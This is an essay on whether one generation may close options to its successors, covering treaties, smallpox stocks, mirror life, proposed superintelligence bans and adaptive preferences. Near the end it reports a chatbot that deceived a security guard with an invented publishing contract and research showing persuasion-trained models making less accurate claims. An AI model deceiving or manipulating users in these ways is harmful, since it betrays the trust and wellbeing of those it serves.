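People who ban a technology also don't know what later generations might have used it for, as the case of helium shows. But people can be unaware of a technology's dangers too. In 1954, American scientists expected a test bomb to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because a form of lithium they had assumed would not react contributed more energy than the form they were counting on.

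Successors can usually correct a mistaken ban more easily than a mistaken release. They can lift a ban if they still have the knowledge, but they can't recall a plague. In that sense, releasing a technology often forecloses later choices, while banning it usually doesn't, unless the ban's enforcers have become too powerful to remove.

### When a ban may be justified

Together, these arguments suggest four tests for a generation that wants to deny its successors a technology.

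- **Destructiveness.** Using the technology would destroy far more options than it adds, including those of people who never agreed to its use.
- **Agreement.** Successors with almost any values would want protection from it.
- **Narrowness.** The ban covers the dangerous use and leaves related research open.
- **Reversibility.** Successors can lift the ban, and dismantle whatever enforces it, if they learn that the danger has passed.

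The test of agreement is consistent with Brown Weiss's refusal to predict what later generations will value. We can be fairly sure that people in 2300 won't want a disease that kills most of them, even if we don't know what else they will want. Critics and defenders of the intrinsic value of options can both accept all four tests.

### Four attempts at restraint

Governments and scientists have already faced such decisions about germ warfare, blinding weapons, smallpox and a kind of organism that does not yet exist.

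| Case | What people closed | Who decided | How others could reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975 | Developing, making and stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons | Governments, by treaty | A state can withdraw with three months' notice |
| Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | Using or transferring lasers designed to blind people permanently | Governments, by treaty | A state can withdraw with a year's notice |
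| Last smallpox stocks | Nothing yet, because governments keep postponing destruction | The World Health Assembly, in which member states of the World Health Organization vote | The stocks still exist |
| Mirror life, since December 2024 | Creating bacteria built from mirror-image molecules | Scientists, by public appeal | Any laboratory or funder could ignore the appeal |

The Biological Weapons Convention is suitably narrow, because it restricts purposes instead of organisms. Laboratories may keep dangerous germs in quantities they can justify for vaccines, protection or other peaceful work. The treaty has been much weaker in practice, since it provides for no regular inspections. The Soviet Union helped found it and then secretly ran a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people,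 and Russia's president acknowledged the programme only in 1992. Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

The treaty may still have made a difference. Governments that cheat do it in secret, which suggests that they expect open violation to hurt them. But a treaty between states doesn't remove the danger from small groups, and Bostrom notes that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought biological weapons.

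The protocol on blinding lasers appears to have held better. Governments agreed on it before armies relied on such weapons, and no army is known to have used them widely since. It still allows lasers for aiming and measuring distance, even though these can blind people by accident. But its success is weak evidence that bans work, because armies had other ways to disable an enemy and may have given up little.

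Governments have had much more trouble restricting a weapon they already want. The protocol belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which states also discuss weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that in November 2026, 128 states agreed to work towards rules on these weapons by 2028 but left open whether the rules would be binding. Nearly 100 wanted a binding treaty soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel objected, and any one member can block a proposal. By then, many drones in Ukraine were steering themselves over the last 500 metres to a target, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

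Governments have argued openly about whether to keep the smallpox virus or give up the option of studying it. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination ended it, and the World Health Assembly declared it eradicated in 1980. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially keep the virus. The Assembly recommended June 1999 as the date for destroying it, postponed this until 2002 at the latest, and then allowed the laboratories to keep it for research. Member states have discussed the matter several times since without setting a new date.

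Those who want to destroy the remaining smallpox stocks point to the danger of theft or escape. In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham died after catching the virus, which had probably escaped from a laboratory in her building. Those who want to keep the stocks argue that researchers need the live virus to test drugs, vaccines and diagnostic tests in case someone else has hidden samples. This appeal to quasi-option value weakens as researchers finish that work, so a reason for postponing destruction once may not justify postponing it again.

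Scientists published the smallpox virus's genetic sequence in the 1990s, and in 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had assembled the related horsepox virus from DNA they had ordered. Because a skilled group might now rebuild the smallpox virus, destroying the remaining stocks would no longer permanently remove the option of studying it. That weakens the case for keeping the stocks, but destroying them would also protect people less than it once would have.

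Mirror life is further from reality. Proteins and DNA have a handedness, like gloves, and a mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite versions. Immune systems, and the viruses and microbes that keep bacteria in check, recognise molecules largely by shape, so they might fail to stop it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. They asked that nobody create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

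The scientists kept their appeal narrow. They supported further work on mirror-image molecules that can't reproduce, some of which may make longer-lasting medicines. They also thought nobody could make a mirror bacterium for at least ten years, so the appeal has not yet had to stop anyone able to make one.

In these cases, people found it easiest to give up technologies that nobody yet depended on. But four cases are too few to show that early bans generally work, and governments may simply agree to ban what they never much wanted.

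### Prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe

On 22 October 2025, scientists and public figures called for a prohibition on superintelligence, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, organised their Statement on Superintelligence and defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories do not want the prohibition lifted until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported over 50,000 signatures.

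*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the call. He says it "is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. The signatories also allow for narrower AI tools in fields such as health and energy.

The Statement passes the test of destructiveness only if superintelligence would probably kill people or take control from them. Many signatories fear this, but nobody can check it the way virologists can check what smallpox does. The test of agreement is also harder to pass, because successors might badly want a superintelligence that cured their diseases and did what they asked. The Statement's conditions partly address this, since they would let people build superintelligence if it became safe.

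The one-sentence Statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree, or how many dissenters would be too many. A very strict standard could let a small minority make the prohibition permanent, and with a loose one, companies might find enough friendly experts to lift it early. The condition for mirror life is also hard to apply, because the most direct evidence about something new often comes from building it.

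The extent of public support is also unclear. The Institute released a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported the present lack of regulation. The poll covered only Americans, and the campaign's organisers released it, so it is weak evidence of what people elsewhere want.

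### A permanent ban in American law

The American politicians Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar went further in September 2026. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence, a temporary pause on other advanced AI, and a search for international agreements to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

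The bill defines superintelligence broadly, according to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. The definition includes systems that match human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part of this definition doesn't require a system to outperform all humans, but the Statement's does. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the company's president said might count as artificial general intelligence. A court might well decide that the permanent ban covers systems already in use, and those would be much harder to give up than blinding lasers were.

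Landes explains in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* that the pause would apply to systems that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and would last until a new federal department has set up safety reviews. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari urged them to take up the matter, but both versions of the bill were still in committee.

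Landes points out that a later Congress could repeal even a "permanent" ban, so successors would keep the option of reopening the question. An international agreement might be harder to leave, depending on its withdrawal terms and on how other countries treated those that left.

Enforcement would also differ from Bostrom's case of the easy bomb. The most capable AI models take enormous data centres to train, so inspectors could watch a few companies instead of everybody. This advantage would shrink if researchers found ways to train equally capable models with much less computing power. The authorities would then have to lower the computing threshold and watch more people, or accept that the ban was failing.

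### Preparing to slow down

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asks for much less. They warn that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They say society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories include senior executives. Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives the number of signatories as 1,224, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

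The letter calls on governments to create an option that nobody yet has, but it does not call for anyone to slow down now, which is why people who disagree about the danger could sign it. Mowshowitz quotes one signatory from OpenAI who thinks countries may soon want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Another opposes stopping and promises to fight to ensure that "we don't pause forever".

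Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, finds the letter too mild. He argues that if experts disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, not develop a way to close it later. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, likewise argues that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning. The bridge comparison holds only if a halt to AI is as easy to enforce as a bridge closure, and the letter's main point is that nobody yet knows how to enforce such a halt.

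But the tools that make a slowdown possible could outlast the danger. An international body able to inspect data centres and halt training could later protect established companies or governments from competition. It would be a much smaller version of Bostrom's standby surveillance system, so the test of reversibility applies to it even when nobody is using it.

### The case against restraint

Governments have been reluctant to limit AI mainly because they fear falling behind. Landes reports that the Trump administration treats advanced AI as part of its competition with China and prefers voluntary commitments to binding rules. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

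A version of this argument also applies to later generations, who may inherit a world controlled by a less scrupulous country if only the cautious one stops. That is a good reason for a country not to stop alone, but it does not justify rejecting an agreement that both countries could verify. If superintelligence would be uncontrollable, the country that won the race would not control it either. Bostrom describes this kind of danger separately from the easy bomb because it comes from ordinary governments with strong reasons to go ahead.

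In September 2026 the United States and China announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. Neither measure would limit development, but both might help build the trust that a limit would require.

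Developers face a similar problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares it to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by not cooperating, although both would do better if they cooperated. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. In endorsing the letter, however, OpenAI said this would be needed "at some point in the future". Developers who say it is too early may be right, but they also profit from waiting.

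### Bans that successors can lift

When successors can lift a ban on a technology, they lose the benefits they miss while it lasts. Suppose a technology would provide 10 units of benefit a year, becomes safe after thirty years, and stays banned for forty. Successors lose ten years of safe use, or 100 units. If nobody could ever lift the ban, they would keep losing 10 units every year.

A reversible ban is also risky, because successors may lift it too soon. If the technology never becomes safe, and there is a 5 per cent chance each decade that a government allows it, the chance that this happens within a century is about 40 per cent. An irrevocable ban would prevent this if it held, but enforcing it would probably require something like the surveillance Bostrom describes or an unchallengeable world government, which successors could not get rid of either.

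Whether a ban should be permanent depends on how likely the technology is to become safe and how bad one mistake would be. Successors would lose almost nothing from a permanent ban on a virus whose only use is killing. A permanent ban on superintelligence might deprive them of cures and long lives that nobody can provide now, as Bostrom's calculations about delay suggest. That is a strong reason to prefer a ban that successors can lift, but with more difficulty than an ordinary law, for instance by requiring two successive parliaments to agree. Successors would also need to inherit the research on whether the technology had become safe to decide well whether to lift the ban.

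## Whether people are harmed by losing options they do not miss

A ban that successors are free to lift may last because none of them wants to lift it. People who grow up without a technology, a forest or a right seldom miss it. A critic of the conservation principle can argue that if losing an option harms people only when it leaves them with less of what they want, and successors learn to want what they have, then people are not harmed by losing an option they do not miss.

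This goes further than the case of Nora, who would have baked for forty years whether or not the official closed the other nine trades. Here, losing the option changes how people live. When a river dies, people who would have fished play snooker instead. The critic says they are no worse off if they enjoy snooker as much as they would have enjoyed fishing.

### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a hungry fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster, in *Sour Grapes*, took this as his model of an *adaptive preference*, one formed by adjusting one's wants to the options one has. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster thought that the fox does this unconsciously, to escape the discomfort of wanting what he cannot get. This differs from a deliberate adjustment, such as taking up swimming because a bad knee has made running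 impossible.

Elster used the fable of the fox and the grapes to argue against the view that the right policy is the one that satisfies people's desires. If desires can adapt without limit, that view gives no guidance, because any policy will end up satisfying them. Suppose that villagers want ten things, from clean water to a bus service, and have six of them. Supplying two more would raise the share of satisfied wants from 60 to 80 per cent, but persuading the villagers to stop wanting the four things they lack would raise it to 100 per cent and probably cost the council less. Elster also thought the fox would clearly have been better off with the grapes.

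Breakey explains in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that Elster objects to adapted preferences because they are not autonomous, while Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worry that they hide deprivation from anyone who measures welfare by satisfaction. Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which 48.5 per cent of widowers but only 2.5 per cent of widows described their health as poor or indifferent. He thought the widows had learned to expect very little, not that they were healthier. Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who did not complain about having no clean water until they learned from a government programme that they could have it.

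These cases are strong evidence against treating satisfaction as the only measure of how people are doing. But we recognise the widows' trouble because we already know that illness is bad for people, whether or not they complain of it. It is less clear whether someone is harmed when they adapt to lacking something that people can live well without.

### When adjusting is reasonable

As people grow up, they often adjust their wants to what is possible. A girl who hoped to be an astronaut may become a geologist and love it, even though she would never have taken up geology if the space agency had accepted her. In *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009), the philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences other philosophers had dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational. He distinguishes them from irrational ones by whether the person endorses them on reflection. The geologist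 can look back at how she came to love her work and still be glad of it. Aesop's fox, who calls the grapes sour because he can't reach them, would have to admit that he knows nothing against them. Dale Dorsey goes further in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, arguing that a preference's being adaptive is not in itself a reason to discount it.

Bruckner's test works well for the geologist but badly for Sen's widows, because a woman who has always believed that widows should expect little will approve of her own low expectations.

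Many disabled people say that their lives are good and that they would not want a cure, and onlookers often put this down to adaptation. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes replies that onlookers could dismiss almost anyone's contentment in the same way, including a woman's contentment with being a woman in a sexist society. She argues that they cite adaptation only where they already think the condition is bad, so it cannot be their evidence that the condition is bad. *The Complexities of Adaptive Preferences in Post-compulsory Education* makes a similar point about teenagers who leave school. Some have given up on education altogether, while others have only turned away from one form of it, and a researcher with a fixed idea of a good life may confuse the two.

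Serene Khader takes a middle position in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a book about development work. She reserves the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed under bad conditions, and that the person would probably change under better ones. She does not think people with such preferences have lost the ability to choose for themselves, so she wants aid workers to talk to them, improve their conditions, and see whether the preferences change, rather than override them.

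### People who never had the option

Elster's account of the fox who talks himself out of wanting grapes he cannot have does not fit a child born after the last vine has died. The child never wanted grapes, so he has no discomfort to escape. Bruckner uses "adaptive preference" more widely, to include wants that form around a limit from the start. Everyone's wants form partly in this way. Few people today miss the giant birds that once lived in New Zealand, and nobody considers that irrational.

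The child's contentment is, to that extent, less suspicious than the fox's. But the child also never agreed to go without grapes. According to *Brian Barry, Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice*, teaching notes on an article by the political philosopher Brian Barry, unequal outcomes can be fair when they result from people's own choices, but nobody can be responsible for the physical conditions they inherit. A generation that digs up its vineyards cannot complain about the missing grapes. Its grandchildren can at least object that they did not make that choice. But if what they have instead is just as good, it isn't obvious what they have to complain about.

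On Khader's approach, we would offer people better conditions and see whether their preference survives. We could test the fox by giving him a ladder to the grapes. Once the vines are extinct, nobody can offer the child a grape, and his contentment shows only that a person can be happy without knowing what grapes are like. If vines still grew on the hill and he left them alone, that would be much better evidence that he isn't harmed by going without grapes. Permanently removing an option therefore destroys some of the evidence we would need to judge whether removing it did any harm.

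We also cannot tell whether people's lives have improved or worsened from the fact that they do not miss something. Hardly anyone misses smallpox or duelling. To judge whether an unmissed option was a loss, we need an account of what makes a life go well that does not rely only on how satisfied people say they are.

### Plastic trees

In his 1973 article *What's Wrong with Plastic Trees?*, Martin Krieger guessed that very little was wrong with them. He thought that society shapes how people experience nature, and that artificial trees could give most people the feeling of it. Zwarthoed notes in *Should Future Generations be content with Plastic Trees and Singing Electronic Birds?* that some readers thought Krieger was drawing out what follows if satisfying preferences is all that matters, while others thought he had reduced that idea to absurdity.

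Barry thought people could be harmed by losing options they do not miss. He imagined later people strolling on artificial grass while electronic birds sang overhead, and wrote that "something horrible would have happened to human beings" if they did not miss the real thing, so that their contentment would make matters worse.

Barry still had to say what the living owe such people. He rejected satisfying their preferences, for the reason just given. He also rejected giving them the chance to live a good life as we conceive it, because people today disagree about what that is and it would be presumptuous to decide for others. He concluded that later generations should have the opportunity to live well by their own standards, which means leaving options open to them. This is very close to Brown Weiss's principle, and Barry admitted that it needed more work.

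Zwarthoed imagines that the money people saved by letting a rare warbler die out paid for a vaccine against the common cold. Their successors lose one option and gain another, so if options matter because they satisfy preferences, the trade looks fine. A defender of preserving options can answer that nobody knows what successors will want, so it is safer to leave them more. But this answer assumes that their wants form independently of what they inherit. If people come to like whatever they grow up with, one option is enough, and the living could even ensure this by teaching their children to enjoy what will be left, such as plastic.

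Her point weakens the argument from ignorance, on which Carter and Brown Weiss both rely. A generation that shapes its successors' wants does not need to predict them. The argument holds only to the extent that wants cannot be controlled, though that extent is considerable. Parents rarely pass on their taste in music, let alone determine the tastes of people two centuries from now. Some psychologists also think that humans evolved an inborn attraction to living things. If so, successors might miss birds whatever their parents taught them. But Zwarthoed reports that the evidence supports inborn fears of nature more than inborn love of it.

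Her own answer draws on Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law who held that people can run their own lives only if they have an adequate range of options. Raz imagined a man who has fallen into a pit where he will always have enough to eat. All his choices are trivial, so he cannot lead a life of his own, however cheerful he is. Raz also imagined a woman who shares an island with a beast that wants to eat her. Her choices all matter enormously, but she can think only about staying alive. An adequate range lies between these extremes and is varied enough for people to exercise all the abilities they are driven to use, such as moving about, imagining, feeling affection and occupying the mind.

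Zwarthoed concedes that a world without living things might pass that test, since people could still have gyms, novels and mathematics. She therefore reads Raz as requiring options that let people develop each ability to the full if they wish. On this reading, it matters whether nature does something that nothing else can. She cites a study in which students proofread better after time in a nature reserve than after time in a city or relaxing indoors, and research suggesting that nature builds confidence because people can see more clearly there what they can and cannot control.

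This evidence is thin, and Zwarthoed presents it with care. The studies involve people who have lived with trees all their lives, so they don't show what people who had never seen one would lack. The demand for full development may also be too strong. Steering by the stars and composing Latin verse each develop the mind in a way that nothing else quite does, but few people think that letting them die out would wrong anybody. Still, Zwarthoed describes a way in which contented people can be deprived, and her account is persuasive when the remaining options are as poor as those in the pit.

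In *Neutrality, nature, and intergenerational justice*, Clark (2020) considers a harder version of Barry's world, called the Horrible World, where technology meets everyone's basic needs, the institutions are otherwise just, and people have an adequate set of options. She argues that leaving successors such a world would still be unjust. Someone who wants to live as a samurai today will look odd but can still make the sword and armour and try, whereas nobody in the Horrible World can be a birdwatcher. Ordinary changes of fashion only make a way of life unpopular, but here the earlier generation has made one impossible, and so has decided in advance what kinds of lives later people may lead.

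Clark defends the entitlement claim, and her argument does not depend on whether anyone misses the birds. It also doesn't show that anyone is worse off without them, because a person can suffer an injustice and be no less happy. As she acknowledges, how much the claim protects depends on how broadly one describes a way of life. A way of life described as "being outside" will survive almost anything, but one described as skiing on real snow at a particular resort may not last thirty years.

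Her examples also give reason to doubt that successors will all be content. She mentions a later Fijian who wants to live on the island of his ancestors, which the sea has covered. Among billions of people, some will read about what was lost and want it badly. The critic's argument applies only to losses that nobody misses, and those may be rarer than losses that most people don't miss.

### Successors who would not otherwise exist

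Some of these successors face another obstacle to complaining. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit pointed out that large decisions change who is born. If a government dams a valley, people move, meet different partners and conceive children at different times. A child conceived a month later grows from a different egg and sperm, and so is a different person. Someone born long after the dam cannot say that she would have been better off without it, because she would never have lived. If her life is worth living, the dam seems not to have harmed her. Philosophers call this the *non-identity problem*.

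How soon it applies depends on how quickly the changes spread. Suppose that, because of the dam, 1 per cent of the next generation are people who would not otherwise have existed. Their children would not have existed either. If couples form at random, the share of such people rises to about 2 per cent after one more generation, 4 per cent after two, 47 per cent after six and over 99 per cent after nine, or roughly 250 years. It would rise faster if the decision disrupted more lives at the start. Most of the builders' grandchildren can therefore say that the dam made them worse off, but almost nobody alive in 2300 could.

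The non-identity problem applies whether or not people are content. If it showed that losing a river nobody misses harms nobody, it would also show that poisoned groundwater harms nobody, even if people hate it, as long as their lives were still worth living. Few philosophers accept that, and Parfit treated it as a reason to look for complaints that do not compare a person's life with what it would otherwise have been. There are several such complaints, but some are weaker than others when the people affected are content.

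| Complaint | Does it survive if different people exist? | Does it survive if they are content? |
|---|---|---|
| "I would have been better off." | No | Only if there is more to a good life than satisfaction |
| "The people who would have lived instead would have been better off than we are." | Yes | Only if there is more to a good life than satisfaction |
| "My life falls below a decent minimum." | Yes | Only if the minimum covers more than satisfaction |
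| "You decided what lives we could lead." | Yes | Yes |

Parfit favoured a version of the second complaint. He thought that when the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than the people who would otherwise have lived. The last complaint is Clark's. Brown Weiss's claim that a generation holds its rights as a group, whoever its members are, belongs with it. The duty of respect does too, because founders who write an unamendable clause insult whoever comes after them.

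People in the distant future cannot bring these complaints to those responsible. Meyer (2008), in *Intergenerational Justice*, notes that remote future people do not have even the potential to exercise power over the living. The living have to work out for themselves whether future people have a complaint, and they have a stake in the answer.

### Forgetting what was there

So far the argument has assumed that people lose track of what earlier generations had. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly suggested that this had happened in his own profession, with each generation taking the stocks it found at the start of its career as normal and measuring later losses from there. The standard therefore fell as stocks declined, which he called the *shifting baseline syndrome*.

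For *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California* (2005), Sáenz-Arroyo, Roberts and colleagues interviewed 108 Mexican fishers from three generations, in waters where fish had declined steeply over the previous sixty years. Old fishers listed five times as many depleted species as young fishers did, and four times as many places where the fishing used to be good. They had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs. Few young fishers realised that large species had ever been common.

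The figure for grouper exaggerates the decline somewhat, because someone who has fished for fifty years has had many more chances of a lucky catch than someone who has fished for five, though luck could hardly account for a factor of 25. Old men may also remember the past as better than it was. A 2008 study, *Shifting environmental and cognitive baselines in the upper Gulf of California*, concluded from the knowledge of 49 fishers that fishery resources had fallen by at least 60 per cent in fifty years. Researchers who use memories to establish that the fish declined can't then use the same decline to show that the young have forgotten it.

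Sarah Papworth and colleagues made a similar criticism in 2009, arguing that researchers should speak of a shifting baseline only where independent data show that the environment changed and people's perceptions fit those data. A difference between the perceptions of old and young people is not enough. Historical documents can help provide evidence of change. Sáenz-Arroyo (2006) reviewed early travellers' reports from the Gulf of California, where a pearl oyster fishery had lasted two thousand years before it collapsed, and recommended that managers consult such reports before deciding how to look after the sea today. Travellers exaggerate too, but they wrote without knowing what later readers would want to prove.

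Even if the fishers' memories are accurate, the interviews do not show that forgetting protected the young from harm. The number of species a man can name shows what he knows about the Gulf but very little about how well he lives. A young fisher who catches less grouper earns less, whether or not he has heard of the old catches. He may also be unaware of those catches without having adapted to their loss. If he learned what his grandfather used to catch, he might be furious, in which case his silence was never a sign that he didn't want the fish. To find out whether he had adapted, the interviewer would have to tell him about the old catches and ask again.

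Forgetting makes later losses easier to inflict. Clark imagines a community that votes each year to give up one acre of a hundred-acre forest, first for a factory, then for a museum, and so on. When fifty acres are left, people who have never known more will take fifty as the standard. They will resist losing the fiftieth acre far more than they will work to regain the fifty-first. A cleared acre rarely goes back to forest, but voters can reconsider a spared one every year, so the forest keeps shrinking. Each generation may be fairly content with the forest it has, even though none of them chose the overall result.

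### AI that shapes wants

Nobody set out to make young fishers expect fewer grouper, but AI systems may come to influence what people want more directly, because they talk to people while those people are deciding. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* borrows a distinction from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. Someone who *opts* for a new life faces the decision as her own, knowing that she is giving up another life. Someone who *converts* comes under pressure that overwhelms her judgement, and someone who *drifts* takes small steps without noticing where they lead. The distinction concerns how a person came to her life, so a life she drifted into may still be satisfying and one she opted for may be painful.

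The paper's opening case is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts. Over several months a chatbot praised his work, then claimed to have negotiated an advance of 100,000 yuan and a 30 per cent royalty, and sent him to a real address to sign the contract, where nobody met him. He printed more than five hundred pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's offices to demand an explanation. The guard knew what he had lost and was angry about it, so his case does not illustrate the paper's main concern very well. A more troubling case is a user whom a system guides into a career that suits her well enough, and who never learns what else she might have wanted.

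The paper offers an argument but no data on how often this happens. It accepts that teachers, families and markets have always shaped what people aspire to, but argues that AI can do something new by compressing many loose influences into one path that looks finished and self-chosen before the person has had time to test it. A young woman with a stern father, a dreamy aunt and a sceptical friend hears three views of her prospects, but she may hear only one if she and everyone she knows consult the same assistant.

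A system trained to maximise satisfaction could do what the council did when it talked villagers out of their wants, even if its developers never intended this. Its training rewards it equally for giving people what they want and for leading them to want what it can give. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an extreme case, in which believers use technology to make their children's convictions almost unchangeable. The children might be perfectly content with this lock-in, and if they were, anyone who thinks that only satisfaction matters would have no reason to object.

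Experiments show that AI can change what people think, though this is not quite the same as changing what they want. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The conversations moved people's opinions, and in one part of the research more than a third of the effect remained a month later. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. However, participants reported only how far they agreed with a policy, and someone can change her mind about a tax in ten minutes without changing what she wants from her life.

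Testing the argument about unmissed options would take years. Researchers could record what people hope for before they start using an assistant, give the assistant to a random subset, and later offer everyone the options it had tended to leave out, explaining what each involves. If the users turned the options down after considering them properly, that would be some evidence that they had lost little. If many took them up, they would have been losing something even while they were content. The comparison needs people who have not been using such assistants, and the options must still exist when researchers offer them.
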